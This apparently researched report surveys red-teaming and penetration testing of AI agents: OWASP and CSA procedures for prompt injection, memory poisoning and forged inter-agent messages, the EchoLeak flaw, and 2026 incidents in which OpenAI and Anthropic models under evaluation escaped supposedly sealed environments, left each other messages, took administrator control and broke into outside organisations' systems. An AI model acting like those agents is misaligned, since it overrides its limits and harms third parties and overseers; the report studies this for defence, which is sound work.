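The Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide is for testers who play the part of an attacker, usually with a goal such as stealing particular data. Its 12 threat categories include attacks on memory, attacks on groups of agents, and "untraceability", where investigators cannot reconstruct what an agent did. A summary of the guide, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists some practical steps. For example, testers use the web proxy Burp to send malicious commands to the interface that controls the agent, and observe whether it accepts them. They also use the credentials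 of a deliberately compromised agent to see which other systems they can reach. The guide leaves threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, to a separate framework called MAESTRO.

The AI Exchange, which helped write that guide, is an OWASP project that began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. OWASP gave it "flagship" status in March 2025. The project's testing chapter, OWASP's *AI security testing*, recommends the red teaming guide as the main method for simulated attacks on agents. It also explains how to plan test coverage and gives a detailed procedure for testing prompt injection. The most recent addition is OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide for builders and defenders that includes assurance testing.

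### A prompt injection test of the email agent

The AI Exchange's procedure has nine steps. For the email agent from the first section, they would go as follows:

1. The tester collects known attacks from a public collection or a testing tool, and sets aside those whose success would not matter. If nobody minds the agent writing a silly poem, attacks that produce one can go.
2. The tester adapts the rest to this agent. The worst outcome is probably a leak of private mail, so one attack is the parcel email with the hidden request for the user's latest bank message.
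3. Each attack gets a matching detection method. The tester could put a fake bank message with an invented reference number in the mailbox, and count the attack as successful if that number appears in an outgoing email. OWASP notes that checks on what the system does are usually more effective than scans of the model's text.
4. The attack has to arrive by the route that a real attacker would use. Here the tester sends an actual email, which passes through the spam filter and any other protection, instead of pasting the text into the model's input.
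5. The tester creates variations, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the formatting, in case a filter recognises only the original wording.
6. The tester runs every attack several times, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live agent.
7. The tester judges how much harm each successful attack did. A reply that contains the bank message is serious. A reply that merely mentions strange instructions in the parcel email is probably not.
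8. The agent fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Anyone can send an email, so the likelihood is high. OWASP advises against dismissing a very harmful result only because it was rare in the test. If an alert would let somebody stop the leak in time, the owner may decide to accept the risk.
9. The tester repeats the test regularly, and at least before each deployment, with an updated set of attacks.

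OWASP also recommends "positive testing", which checks that the agent still does its normal work. An agent that refused to answer any email would pass the injection test but be useless.

This procedure leaves more decisions to the tester than OWASP's test for SQL injection does. In the email test, one tester might run 50 attacks three times each, while another might run 500 attacks 20 times each. OWASP sets no minimum for either number, and how much harm counts as a failure depends on the owner. Two careful testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same agent. OWASP partly allows for this by asking testers to report the observed rates instead of a single pass or fail.

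Another test avoids the problem by leaving out the model. The tester sends a request directly to the tool layer, such as one to send the fake bank message to an outside address. If the message goes out, the model's judgement was the only protection. OWASP warns that a rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) does not count as an enforced control. This test should give the same result every time, and a programmer can fix a failure in code.

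A good rule for the tool layer can still be hard to write. The email agent has to write to strangers, so a ban on outside addresses would make it useless. A narrower rule might stop replies from quoting any message outside the current conversation, but it would also stop a user from forwarding a bank statement to an accountant. As with Capital One's firewall, somebody has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do.

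### What the guides inherit and what they add

The AI Exchange's general approach to AI security testing would be familiar to a web tester, and Weissman's method already contained most of its steps. The tester agrees on the goals and scope, studies the system, identifies threats, designs attacks and carries them out. The tester then assesses the risks, plans repairs and retests.

OWASP also advises testers to define the minimum coverage beforehand and to list every category of threat they did not test among their findings. Clients in the UK study by Knowles and colleagues often did not know what they were buying, and this advice would help them as much as it helps buyers of agent tests.

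A penetration test of an agent should cover the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and the communication between agents. Tools and infrastructure mostly need conventional tests. For example, an agent may reach its tools through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. That server may have a SQL injection flaw, or the kind of request forgery flaw that exposed Capital One. An attacker could get in through either flaw even if the model resisted every malicious email.

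Memory is the clearest addition. Suppose the email agent keeps notes about its user's preferences, and a stranger writes that invoices from a certain address never need approval. The agent saves the claim as a note but does nothing harmful that day. A week later, it pays an invoice from that address. A tester who starts every attack with a fresh agent would never find this weakness. "Stored" flaws in web applications are similar, but the harmful input there was usually code that a programmer could neutralise, while the agent's note is an ordinary sentence that could well be true.

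Attacks can also build up over several messages. OWASP recommends testing single messages and longer exchanges separately, because an agent that refuses a request on the first turn may agree to a reworded version by the tenth. Longer tests cost more to run and have far more possible paths, so testers can cover a smaller share of them.

When several agents work together, one can pass an attack on to another. A calendar agent might read a malicious invitation and forward its text to the email agent, which trusts the calendar agent more than it trusts an outside sender. Testers should therefore try to forge messages between agents and check whether an agent with few permissions can get one with more permissions to act for it.

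The guides also cover testing the person who approves the agent's actions. A tester might trigger 40 harmless approval requests and then a harmful one, to see whether that person is still reading them. Traditional red teams also try to deceive staff, for example with fake emails, but in these tests the misleading request comes from the company's own software.

### Requirements and controls

A verification standard would set a pass mark for these tests. OWASP has a project for one, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which is modelled on its web standard and has a part on agents. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as a technical specification in 2025, and then as a European standard. Under these requirements, developers must test an AI system before releasing it, and organisations that run one must test it before putting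 it into service. The requirements cover AI in general, so they apply to an email agent but don't specify which attacks it should withstand.

OWASP describes its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* as a common way for agent platforms to provide "hooks", points at which other software can inspect an action and stop it. A company could write a rule such as "ask the user before emailing anyone new" and apply it to agents from different suppliers. According to Forkast, Zenity developed the standard and launched it in May 2026, then donated it to OWASP. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials.

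Both projects respond to the difficulty of testing an agent's rules, which Microsoft points out are often scattered across the system prompt, the application's code, content filters and other places. A tester then has to find them all before checking whether they work. With a standard hook, the tester can send forbidden actions to one known place. But an agent could have every hook in the standard and still leak the bank message if nobody wrote a rule against it.

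### Government programmes

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to support industry standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on their security and identity. NIST's early work in this area consisted mainly of consultations, including one on threats to agents and one on how agents should prove their identity and receive permissions. It makes sense to settle these questions first, because a tester cannot check whether an agent exceeded its authority if nobody recorded what that authority was. The consultations are still some way from a test procedure like those in NIST's 2008 guide.

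Forkast reports that the Agent Control Standard, the Agentic AI Foundation and NIST's initiative are not formally coordinated, though it expects their work to fit together. The history of cloud security gives some support to that expectation, because the Cloud Controls Matrix linked its requirements to those of other standards. OWASP has begun to publish similar cross-references for AI.

Cybersecurity agencies in the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were more cautious in their May 2026 joint guidance on agents. According to Trent's (2026) summary in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, they advised starting with low-risk tasks and, until evaluation methods mature, assuming that agents will behave unexpectedly. The agencies evidently did not think the existing guides were enough to show that an agent is safe for sensitive work.

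### Is AI red teaming a branch of security testing?

Meucci's role in both OWASP guides suggests that web testing methods carry over to AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, and that the two communities should merge.

They mainly argue that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether it leads through the model or through ordinary software, so a team that tests only one of these imitates an attacker poorly. They also argue that it would be wasteful to rebuild what security testers already have, such as structured threat models, shared tools and rules of engagement (written agreements about what a red team may do). Security testing has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

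For evidence, they use a review of published research that several of them had helped to write. It covered 69 papers on cyber red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming, and recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned:

- The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.
- All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None mentioned pre-engagement work (agreeing on goals and rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software.

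Part of this contrast follows from how the papers were sorted, since a paper about AI red teaming will attack an AI system. Research papers are also an imperfect guide to commercial work, where the parties may agree on the scope in an unpublished contract. The missing pre-engagement stage is more significant, because without an agreed attacker and goal, a team can report that it made a model misbehave, but the owner can't tell whether this matters.

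The opposing view is that AI systems differ in kind from software and that their testers should concentrate on the problems unique to AI. Sinha and colleagues attribute parts of this view to several authors. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager discussed separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) for AI, with their own rules. Julie Peterson, writing for the AI security company TrojAI, warned that a cybersecurity framework could impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming while the technology is changing quickly.

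The case for separate disclosure centres is strong. In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor, which releases a patch for particular versions. But an attack on a language model may work on models from several companies, and many weaknesses have no known patch. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A centre that knew which models tended to share weaknesses might have warned Google in time.

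There are also practical reasons for separate rules. The usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith researchers, who may violate the policies just by trying an attack. Some of the harms that AI red teams look for, such as damage to a user's mental health, can occur without an attacker. A psychologist might be better at finding these harms than a penetration tester, who has no special skill in it.

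Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are the same in kind even if the systems are not. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which describes AI failures as unpredictable, difficult to explain and often impossible to patch. They argue more convincingly that security has dealt with unpatchable flaws before. Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses, has no general fix, so engineers block the known attacks and add other layers of protection. Two of the lead authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs one of the oldest centres for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws, so they are not entirely neutral about the need for a new centre.

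The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Sinha and colleagues also cite Longpre's proposal as a call to apply software security's practice of coordinated disclosure to AI. Whether AI needs its own centres is a separate question from how to test an agent. The argument for inheriting methods from software security seems stronger for agents, because an attack does its damage through email, files or payments, which security testers already know how to examine. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gives harmful advice, because it may have no tools to test.

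The precedents are less reassuring than Sinha and colleagues imply. Security testing came to cover mobile apps and cloud services, but some of the standards and permissions that testers needed arrived many years late. Treating agents as another kind of software would save testers from starting over but would not guarantee good methods soon.

### Testing the system as well as the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also complain that AI red teams concentrate on models. They trace red teaming to the war games of the Prussian army, where red pieces stood for the enemy, and argue that its original purpose was to question plans before anyone acted on them. In their view, AI companies miss much of the benefit if they start red teaming only once a product exists.

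They propose red teaming both the model, which they call the "micro" level, and the whole system, which they call the "macro" level. The macro level covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team for the email agent might ask whether it needs to answer strangers at all. At the design stage, the team might ask why an agent that answers routine mail can read messages from the bank. If the company removes that access, the parcel attack can no longer expose those messages, regardless of how the model behaves.

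These questions may prevent more harm than another hundred attack emails, and asking them before launch takes much less work than asking them later. But most of the macro level is closer to a design review than to a security test. It has no procedure that two teams could repeat to compare results, and a company could hold meetings and call them red teaming without ever attacking the agent. Majumdar and colleagues seem to recognise the distinction, since they write that much of what now passes for AI red teaming could be structured and automated.

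The newer guides already address part of this criticism. The AI Exchange's penetration test covers tools, infrastructure and communication between agents as well as the model, and the Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide includes the damage a compromised agent could do to connected systems. A buyer can use these documents to check whether a proposed test is too narrow. If the proposal lists only prompts and the model's replies, the test will not cover what the agent can do with a connected mailbox.

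## Is AI agent testing maturing faster, and have incidents or rules set the pace?

The first testing guides for AI agents came out in 2025, about three years after prompt injection was named. For web applications, a testing guide came about six years after the first public description of SQL injection. By this measure, agent testing is maturing much faster, but the result depends on which events mark the start and end of each period.

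The table below dates the eight maturity markers for each technology. The first row is the public description of an important attack or weakness: SQL injection for the web, apps that leak private data for mobile, the theft of credentials through a server's metadata service for the cloud, and prompt injection for agents. The number in brackets is the difference in calendar years from that row. A minus sign means the step came before the description, and a dash means it has no clear date.

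| Marker | Web | Mobile | Cloud | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack described | 1998 | 2010 | About 2014 | 2022 |
| Awareness list | 2003 (5) | 2010 or 2012 (0 or 2) | 2010 (−4) | 2023 (1) |
| Testing guide | 2004 (6) | 2018 (8) | 2015 (1) | 2025 (3) |
| Verification standard | 2009 (11) | 2018 (8) | 2010 (−4) | 2025, for AI in general (3) |
| Dedicated tools | By 2005 (7) | 2010 (0) | 2016 (2) | By 2024 (2) |
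| Independent measurement of tools | 2010 (12) | – | – | – |
| Mandate | 2004 (6) | None for apps in general | 2012 (−2) | 2025 for the most capable models (3), 2027 for high-risk uses (5) |
| Certification | 2004 (6) | 2022 (12) | 2012 (−2) | – |

### From the attack to the guide

The article that introduced SQL injection appeared on 25 December 1998, and OWASP dates version 1.0 of its Testing Guide to December 2004, about six years later. Software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in a blog post on 12 September 2022, and OWASP released its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, three years and two months later.

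But OWASP only started in September 2001, and its volunteers then took a little over three years to produce the web guide, about as long as the AI guide took after Willison's post. Nearly all of the apparent speed-up comes from the two years and nine months before OWASP existed, when web testers had no organisation to write for. AI testers already had OWASP and a project leader who had run the web guide.

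Mandates have sped up much less. The card industry began requiring penetration tests in December 2004, six years after the SQL injection article. The EU's security requirements for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027, five years and three months after prompt injection was named. Under the original timetable, they would have applied in August 2026, a gap of just under four years.

### Starting the clock at the technology's launch

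The table's comparison of cloud computing with agents is misleading. It shows cloud computing getting a testing guide after one year, faster than agents, but FedRAMP did not write its 2015 guidance in response to warnings about the metadata service. Large buyers had been asking cloud providers for security commitments since at least 2010, so most of the steps in the cloud column came before the attack.

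The order changes when measured from each technology's launch. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and its testing guide came 13 years later. Cloud computing took nine years from the launch of Amazon's cloud services in 2006, and mobile apps took about ten from the opening of the App Store in 2008. Agents have no obvious launch date. The AI Testing Guide came three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a little over five years after OpenAI first let developers build on its GPT-3 model in June 2020.

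Agents got a testing guide faster by either date, but the comparison with the web is probably unfair. Web pages in 1991 had no database behind them and so no target for injection attacks. If we count from the late 1990s, when database-backed sites were common, the web guide took perhaps six or seven years, and agents' lead shrinks to between one and four years.

Measured from product launch, mandates are arriving hardly any sooner for AI than they did for cloud. FedRAMP began operating six years after Amazon's cloud launched, and the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements will take effect five years after ChatGPT's launch, or seven and a half years after GPT-3's.

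The larger change was how early the problem became known. Security researchers described SQL injection seven years after the web opened, when many sites already depended on databases. Willison named prompt injection two months before ChatGPT came out, so anyone who built an agent after that could have known about it from the beginning.

### How far the dates can be trusted

Three earlier technologies are too few to establish a trend, and they are not independent. OWASP wrote the guides for web, mobile and AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance, which published the first requirements for cloud services, co-wrote the first guide for agents. The same people would probably be quicker at their third or fourth attempt, even if agents were harder to test than websites. The eight markers also come largely from the history of the web, which may be why the cloud column fits them so badly.

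The publication date of a guide doesn't show when practice improved. On the web, SQL injection attacks apparently kept growing for about six years after the first guide and the first mandate. Agents may be seeing a similar delay. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports an October survey of 501 US security and IT professionals, in which most enterprises deploying agents had already had a security incident involving one. IRONSCALES, the company behind the survey, sells security products, and "incident" can cover anything from a blocked email to a stolen database. Still, the survey came almost a year after the AI Testing Guide, and its results don't suggest that the guide had brought the problem under control.

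### Did the best-known breaches come first?

The guides, mandates and tools for security testing mostly did not follow the famous breaches, although people in the security industry often say that nothing changes until there is a disaster.

| Technology | Best-known incident | Testing guide | Mandate | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | TJX, January 2007 | Before | Before | Before |
| Mobile | XcodeGhost, September 2015 | After | None for apps in general | Before |
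| Cloud | Capital One, July 2019 | Before | Before | Before |

These answers would be the same if we chose Heartland for the web or Stagefright for mobile. The mobile guide is the only step that came after the incident. It appeared more than two years after XcodeGhost, and there is little reason to connect the two. XcodeGhost got into apps through altered copies of Apple's development software, while the guide mostly covers mistakes that app developers make themselves.

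But this test tends to understate the role of incidents, because a breach can only become famous once millions of people depend on a technology, and by then somebody has usually written a guide. Smaller losses may have mattered earlier. The card companies had been paying for fraud for years before 2004, which probably did more to produce their standard than any single theft.

Incidents had a clearer effect on particular weaknesses, where they prompted quick changes. The card industry set dates for phasing out WEP after TJX, Stagefright led to monthly Android updates, and Amazon released a safer metadata service four months after Capital One disclosed its breach. The general duty to test came instead from organisations that could refuse to do business with anyone who didn't comply.

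### EchoLeak

The first widely reported agent incident was a successful test by outside researchers. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months studying Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook. In January 2025 its researchers found that an outsider could get Copilot to leak internal data by emailing a user hidden instructions, even if the user clicked on nothing. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

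Microsoft's Copilot already had a filter for prompt injection and other protections against leaks, but the attack got past them in combination, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025). Testers who checked each protection separately could easily have missed this. It isn't clear what tests Microsoft had run on the whole product, but three months is much longer than most commercial penetration tests last.

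Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very slow. It tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss said part of the delay came from finding the right teams and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the danger sound large, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and thanked Aim for reporting it.

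Microsoft stated that EchoLeak affected no customers, and the flaw's public record at GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation. EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025, a month after the first testing guide for agents, so it cannot have prompted that guide. It may have influenced the AI Testing Guide that November, but it does not seem to have led to any new rule.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

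The most serious incident so far happened during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to show their full abilities. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

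Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin. The system reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards shows that its staff had several chances to stop this:

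- **Late May.** An internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the evaluation and advised that it did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** The shared service had failed, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
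- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** After another alert, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

OpenAI was testing whether the models could break into assigned targets, but it had not established that the test environment could contain models with that ability. Some of the tasks had no solution, which gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere. When the people in charge of incident response let the evaluations resume, they either did not know about the agents' messages or did not see their importance.

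OpenAI then stopped the evaluation and shut down the research model. According to Nolan (2026), it also paused some training for two weeks. It is now building automated tests in which its own models attack its research systems, and a monitor meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI says this monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it designed the monitor after it knew what to look for.

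The incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's products, because the research model ran without ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In later trials of the same kind, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with both.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest case dated from April. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The two organisations that Anthropic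 had reached by publication had not noticed anything.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner firm that ran the exercises, had properly checked beforehand that the environment was sealed, and nobody was watching the runs live. Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had not revealed the problem either. They had never included an exercise with both no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the targets were real.

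Anthropic's first account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, which found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that some models had been reckless. The company also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. A company's first report on its own incident is therefore a poor basis for a new standard. METR, an independent evaluator, is now investigating all four cases.

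Anthropic paused its tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities and some of its training. A month after the first disclosure, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should confirm that the environment is isolated and that each task can be solved. They should tell the model which systems it may attack, monitor every run and stop any that goes out of bounds.

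A penetration tester would recognise most of this list. Human testers agree on their targets and limits before they start, because attacking the wrong company is a crime. In all four incidents, the model's instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Sinha and colleagues had found the same omission in published research on AI red teaming.

Anthropic's practices are the best example here of an incident leading to a testing document, which came only a month later. But they cover only how to test powerful models safely. The 2025 guides mainly address a different danger, in which an outsider turns an agent against its owner. No outsider was involved in the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents, so although the guides came first, following them probably would not have prevented either incident.

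### What lawmakers and regulators did next

US politicians reacted within days. On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. This would require control rather than testing, though developers would presumably have to test that the throttling works.

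The European Commission already had a law it could use. It has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

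The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models internally or with partners. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during research, but some legal experts doubt that the law extends that far. If the exemption applies, the law would not cover the stage at which agents have done the most publicly known damage.

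The order of events resembles that of the card industry, where the rule came before the breach and the breach gave the authorities a reason to enforce it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission proposed the law in 2021, a year before prompt injection had a name.

### Rules that reach agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. A company's testing obligations depend on what its agent is for and which model it runs on.

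Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be able to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Article 9 requires the companies that supply these systems to test them before putting them on the market. Neither article prescribes a penetration test or a number of attack attempts.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

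An agent that screens job applications would normally be covered from December 2027. Its supplier would have to consider attacks like David C's example, in which an applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. The email agent that answers routine messages would probably not count as high-risk, even though it can leak a bank message.

The Commission originally proposed tying the new deadlines to the completion of technical standards. Paul, Weiss reports that the final law dropped this link, so the deadlines apply even if the standards are not ready. Companies therefore know the date but may not know how much testing is enough. The card industry created the same problem when it first required penetration tests without specifying a method.

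Article 55 is stricter. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. This is the closest the Act comes to compulsory red teaming. However, the duty covers only the model, so a company that connects the model to a mailbox does not have to repeat the tests with the mailbox attached.

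The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold as products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities about a flaw that attackers are exploiting (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). From 11 December 2027, they will also have to test their products' security regularly. The law applies to an agent as sold, but not to permissions that a customer later gives it.

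Older procurement and sector rules can also apply to agents, although nobody wrote them with agents in mind. A shop whose agent handles card numbers still needs the card industry's yearly penetration test, and a company that sells an agent to US agencies as a cloud service may need a FedRAMP penetration test. Under an EU law that has applied since January 2025, regulators can require important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. Those tests could include an agent that a bank uses for a critical task, such as approving payments.

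Testers could leave a shop's AI agent out of a security test. The payment card industry's rule requires a test of the network and the applications, but does not require testers to attack a language model. A tester could examine the shop's login page, database and payment server and write a report that meets the requirement without sending the agent a malicious email.

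## What does a test result mean when an agent behaves differently each time?

Suppose the tester sends the shop's agent a malicious email, and the agent ignores it. In a SQL injection test, one clean result would be fairly good evidence about that particular attack, because a database treats the same string the same way every time. A language model may ignore the email once and act on it the next time.

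Selvi, then at the security firm NCC Group, gave an early demonstration in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (2024). Selvi entered a text in OpenAI's test interface that contained an injected instruction to always answer "Secure". The model answered "Insecure", so the attack seemed to have failed, but it worked when Selvi entered exactly the same text again. This was a single example, and Selvi did not report how often the attack failed.

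### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. After the parcel email, for example, the model might give 90% to a token that starts a normal reply and 10% to one that starts a search for the bank's message. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token.

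*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a program calculates these "random" draws from a starting value called the seed. A tester who fixes the seed and all other conditions will therefore get the same text again. But those conditions include the arithmetic, which can change from run to run even at temperature zero.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the first sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the same happens with the second. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. A language model performs many additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the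 resulting tiny differences can change the output when the top two tokens have almost the same score.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by running four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one example, the model's next word had a 49.75% probability of being "know" and 43.91% of being "have" on one set-up. On another, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which is about three problems. The variation was much smaller on larger test sets.

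More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. Another remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving systems have begun to adopt it. However, a tester who uses the agent through a company's online service usually can't choose either remedy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding matters most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1, so rounding probably has the most effect on attacks where the model is close to undecided.

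The agent's surroundings change too. New mail arrives, the date changes, and a tool that worked earlier may time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a webpage or a database row the same, and suggest that developers replay recorded tool outputs instead. They do not measure how much variation the surroundings add. Replaying recorded outputs helps explain why an attack worked, but it is less useful for estimating how often the attack would work in real use, because the recording fixes conditions that normally vary.

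Small differences between runs can grow because an agent reads its own earlier text and actions before each new step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings. They ran each of these 12 combinations ten times on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Depending on the combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero.

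In one task, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in office software, where results varied most on long tasks that used several applications.

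An email agent that works through 40 messages before it opens the malicious one may be in a slightly different state each time it gets there. Setting the temperature to zero will not prevent this. It also does not make the agent safer, because if the most likely token starts the attacker's action, the agent will take that action nearly every time.

### The mathematics of repeated attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts, then each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

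| Success per attempt (*p*) | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

The last column comes from setting (1 − *p*)ᵏ equal to 0.05 and solving for *k*, which gives *k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For an attack that succeeds 1% of the time (*p* = 1%), this is 298.07, so a tester needs 299 tries. A tester who stops after ten tries will miss it about nine times out of ten.

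The same formula shows how little a clean test can prove. If 50 attempts all fail, *p* could be zero or well above it. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 5.8%. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives a quick approximation, here 6%.) At that limit, an attacker with 100 attempts would fail every time with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so 50 clean attempts can't rule out that such an attacker would almost certainly succeed.

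For the email agent, the right value of *k* depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A stranger who has to avoid suspicion may get only a few tries at one mailbox. But Anthropic notes in a 2026 system card, the report it publishes with a new model, that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works once in a thousand tries on average, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding in at least one. Each user gets only one malicious email, so a test at *k* = 1 measures the risk to each user but not to the company that supplies the agent.

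### Why a single average overstates the risk

The formula is valid only if *p* is the same on every try, which is rarely true of real attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time when the email agent is answering mail, but never when it is filing receipts. If the tester tries both tasks equally often, the average success rate is 10%, and the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But if all ten tries are on the same task, the chance is 89% for answering mail and zero for filing receipts, which averages to about 45%.

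Extra attempts add little in scenarios where the attack has usually succeeded already, and nothing where it cannot succeed. If each scenario has its own probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all scenarios. This is lower than the formula's result for the average *p* when the scenarios differ and *k* is more than 1, and otherwise equal to it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this kind of statistical model for jailbreaks, in which users try to get an AI model to break its own rules.

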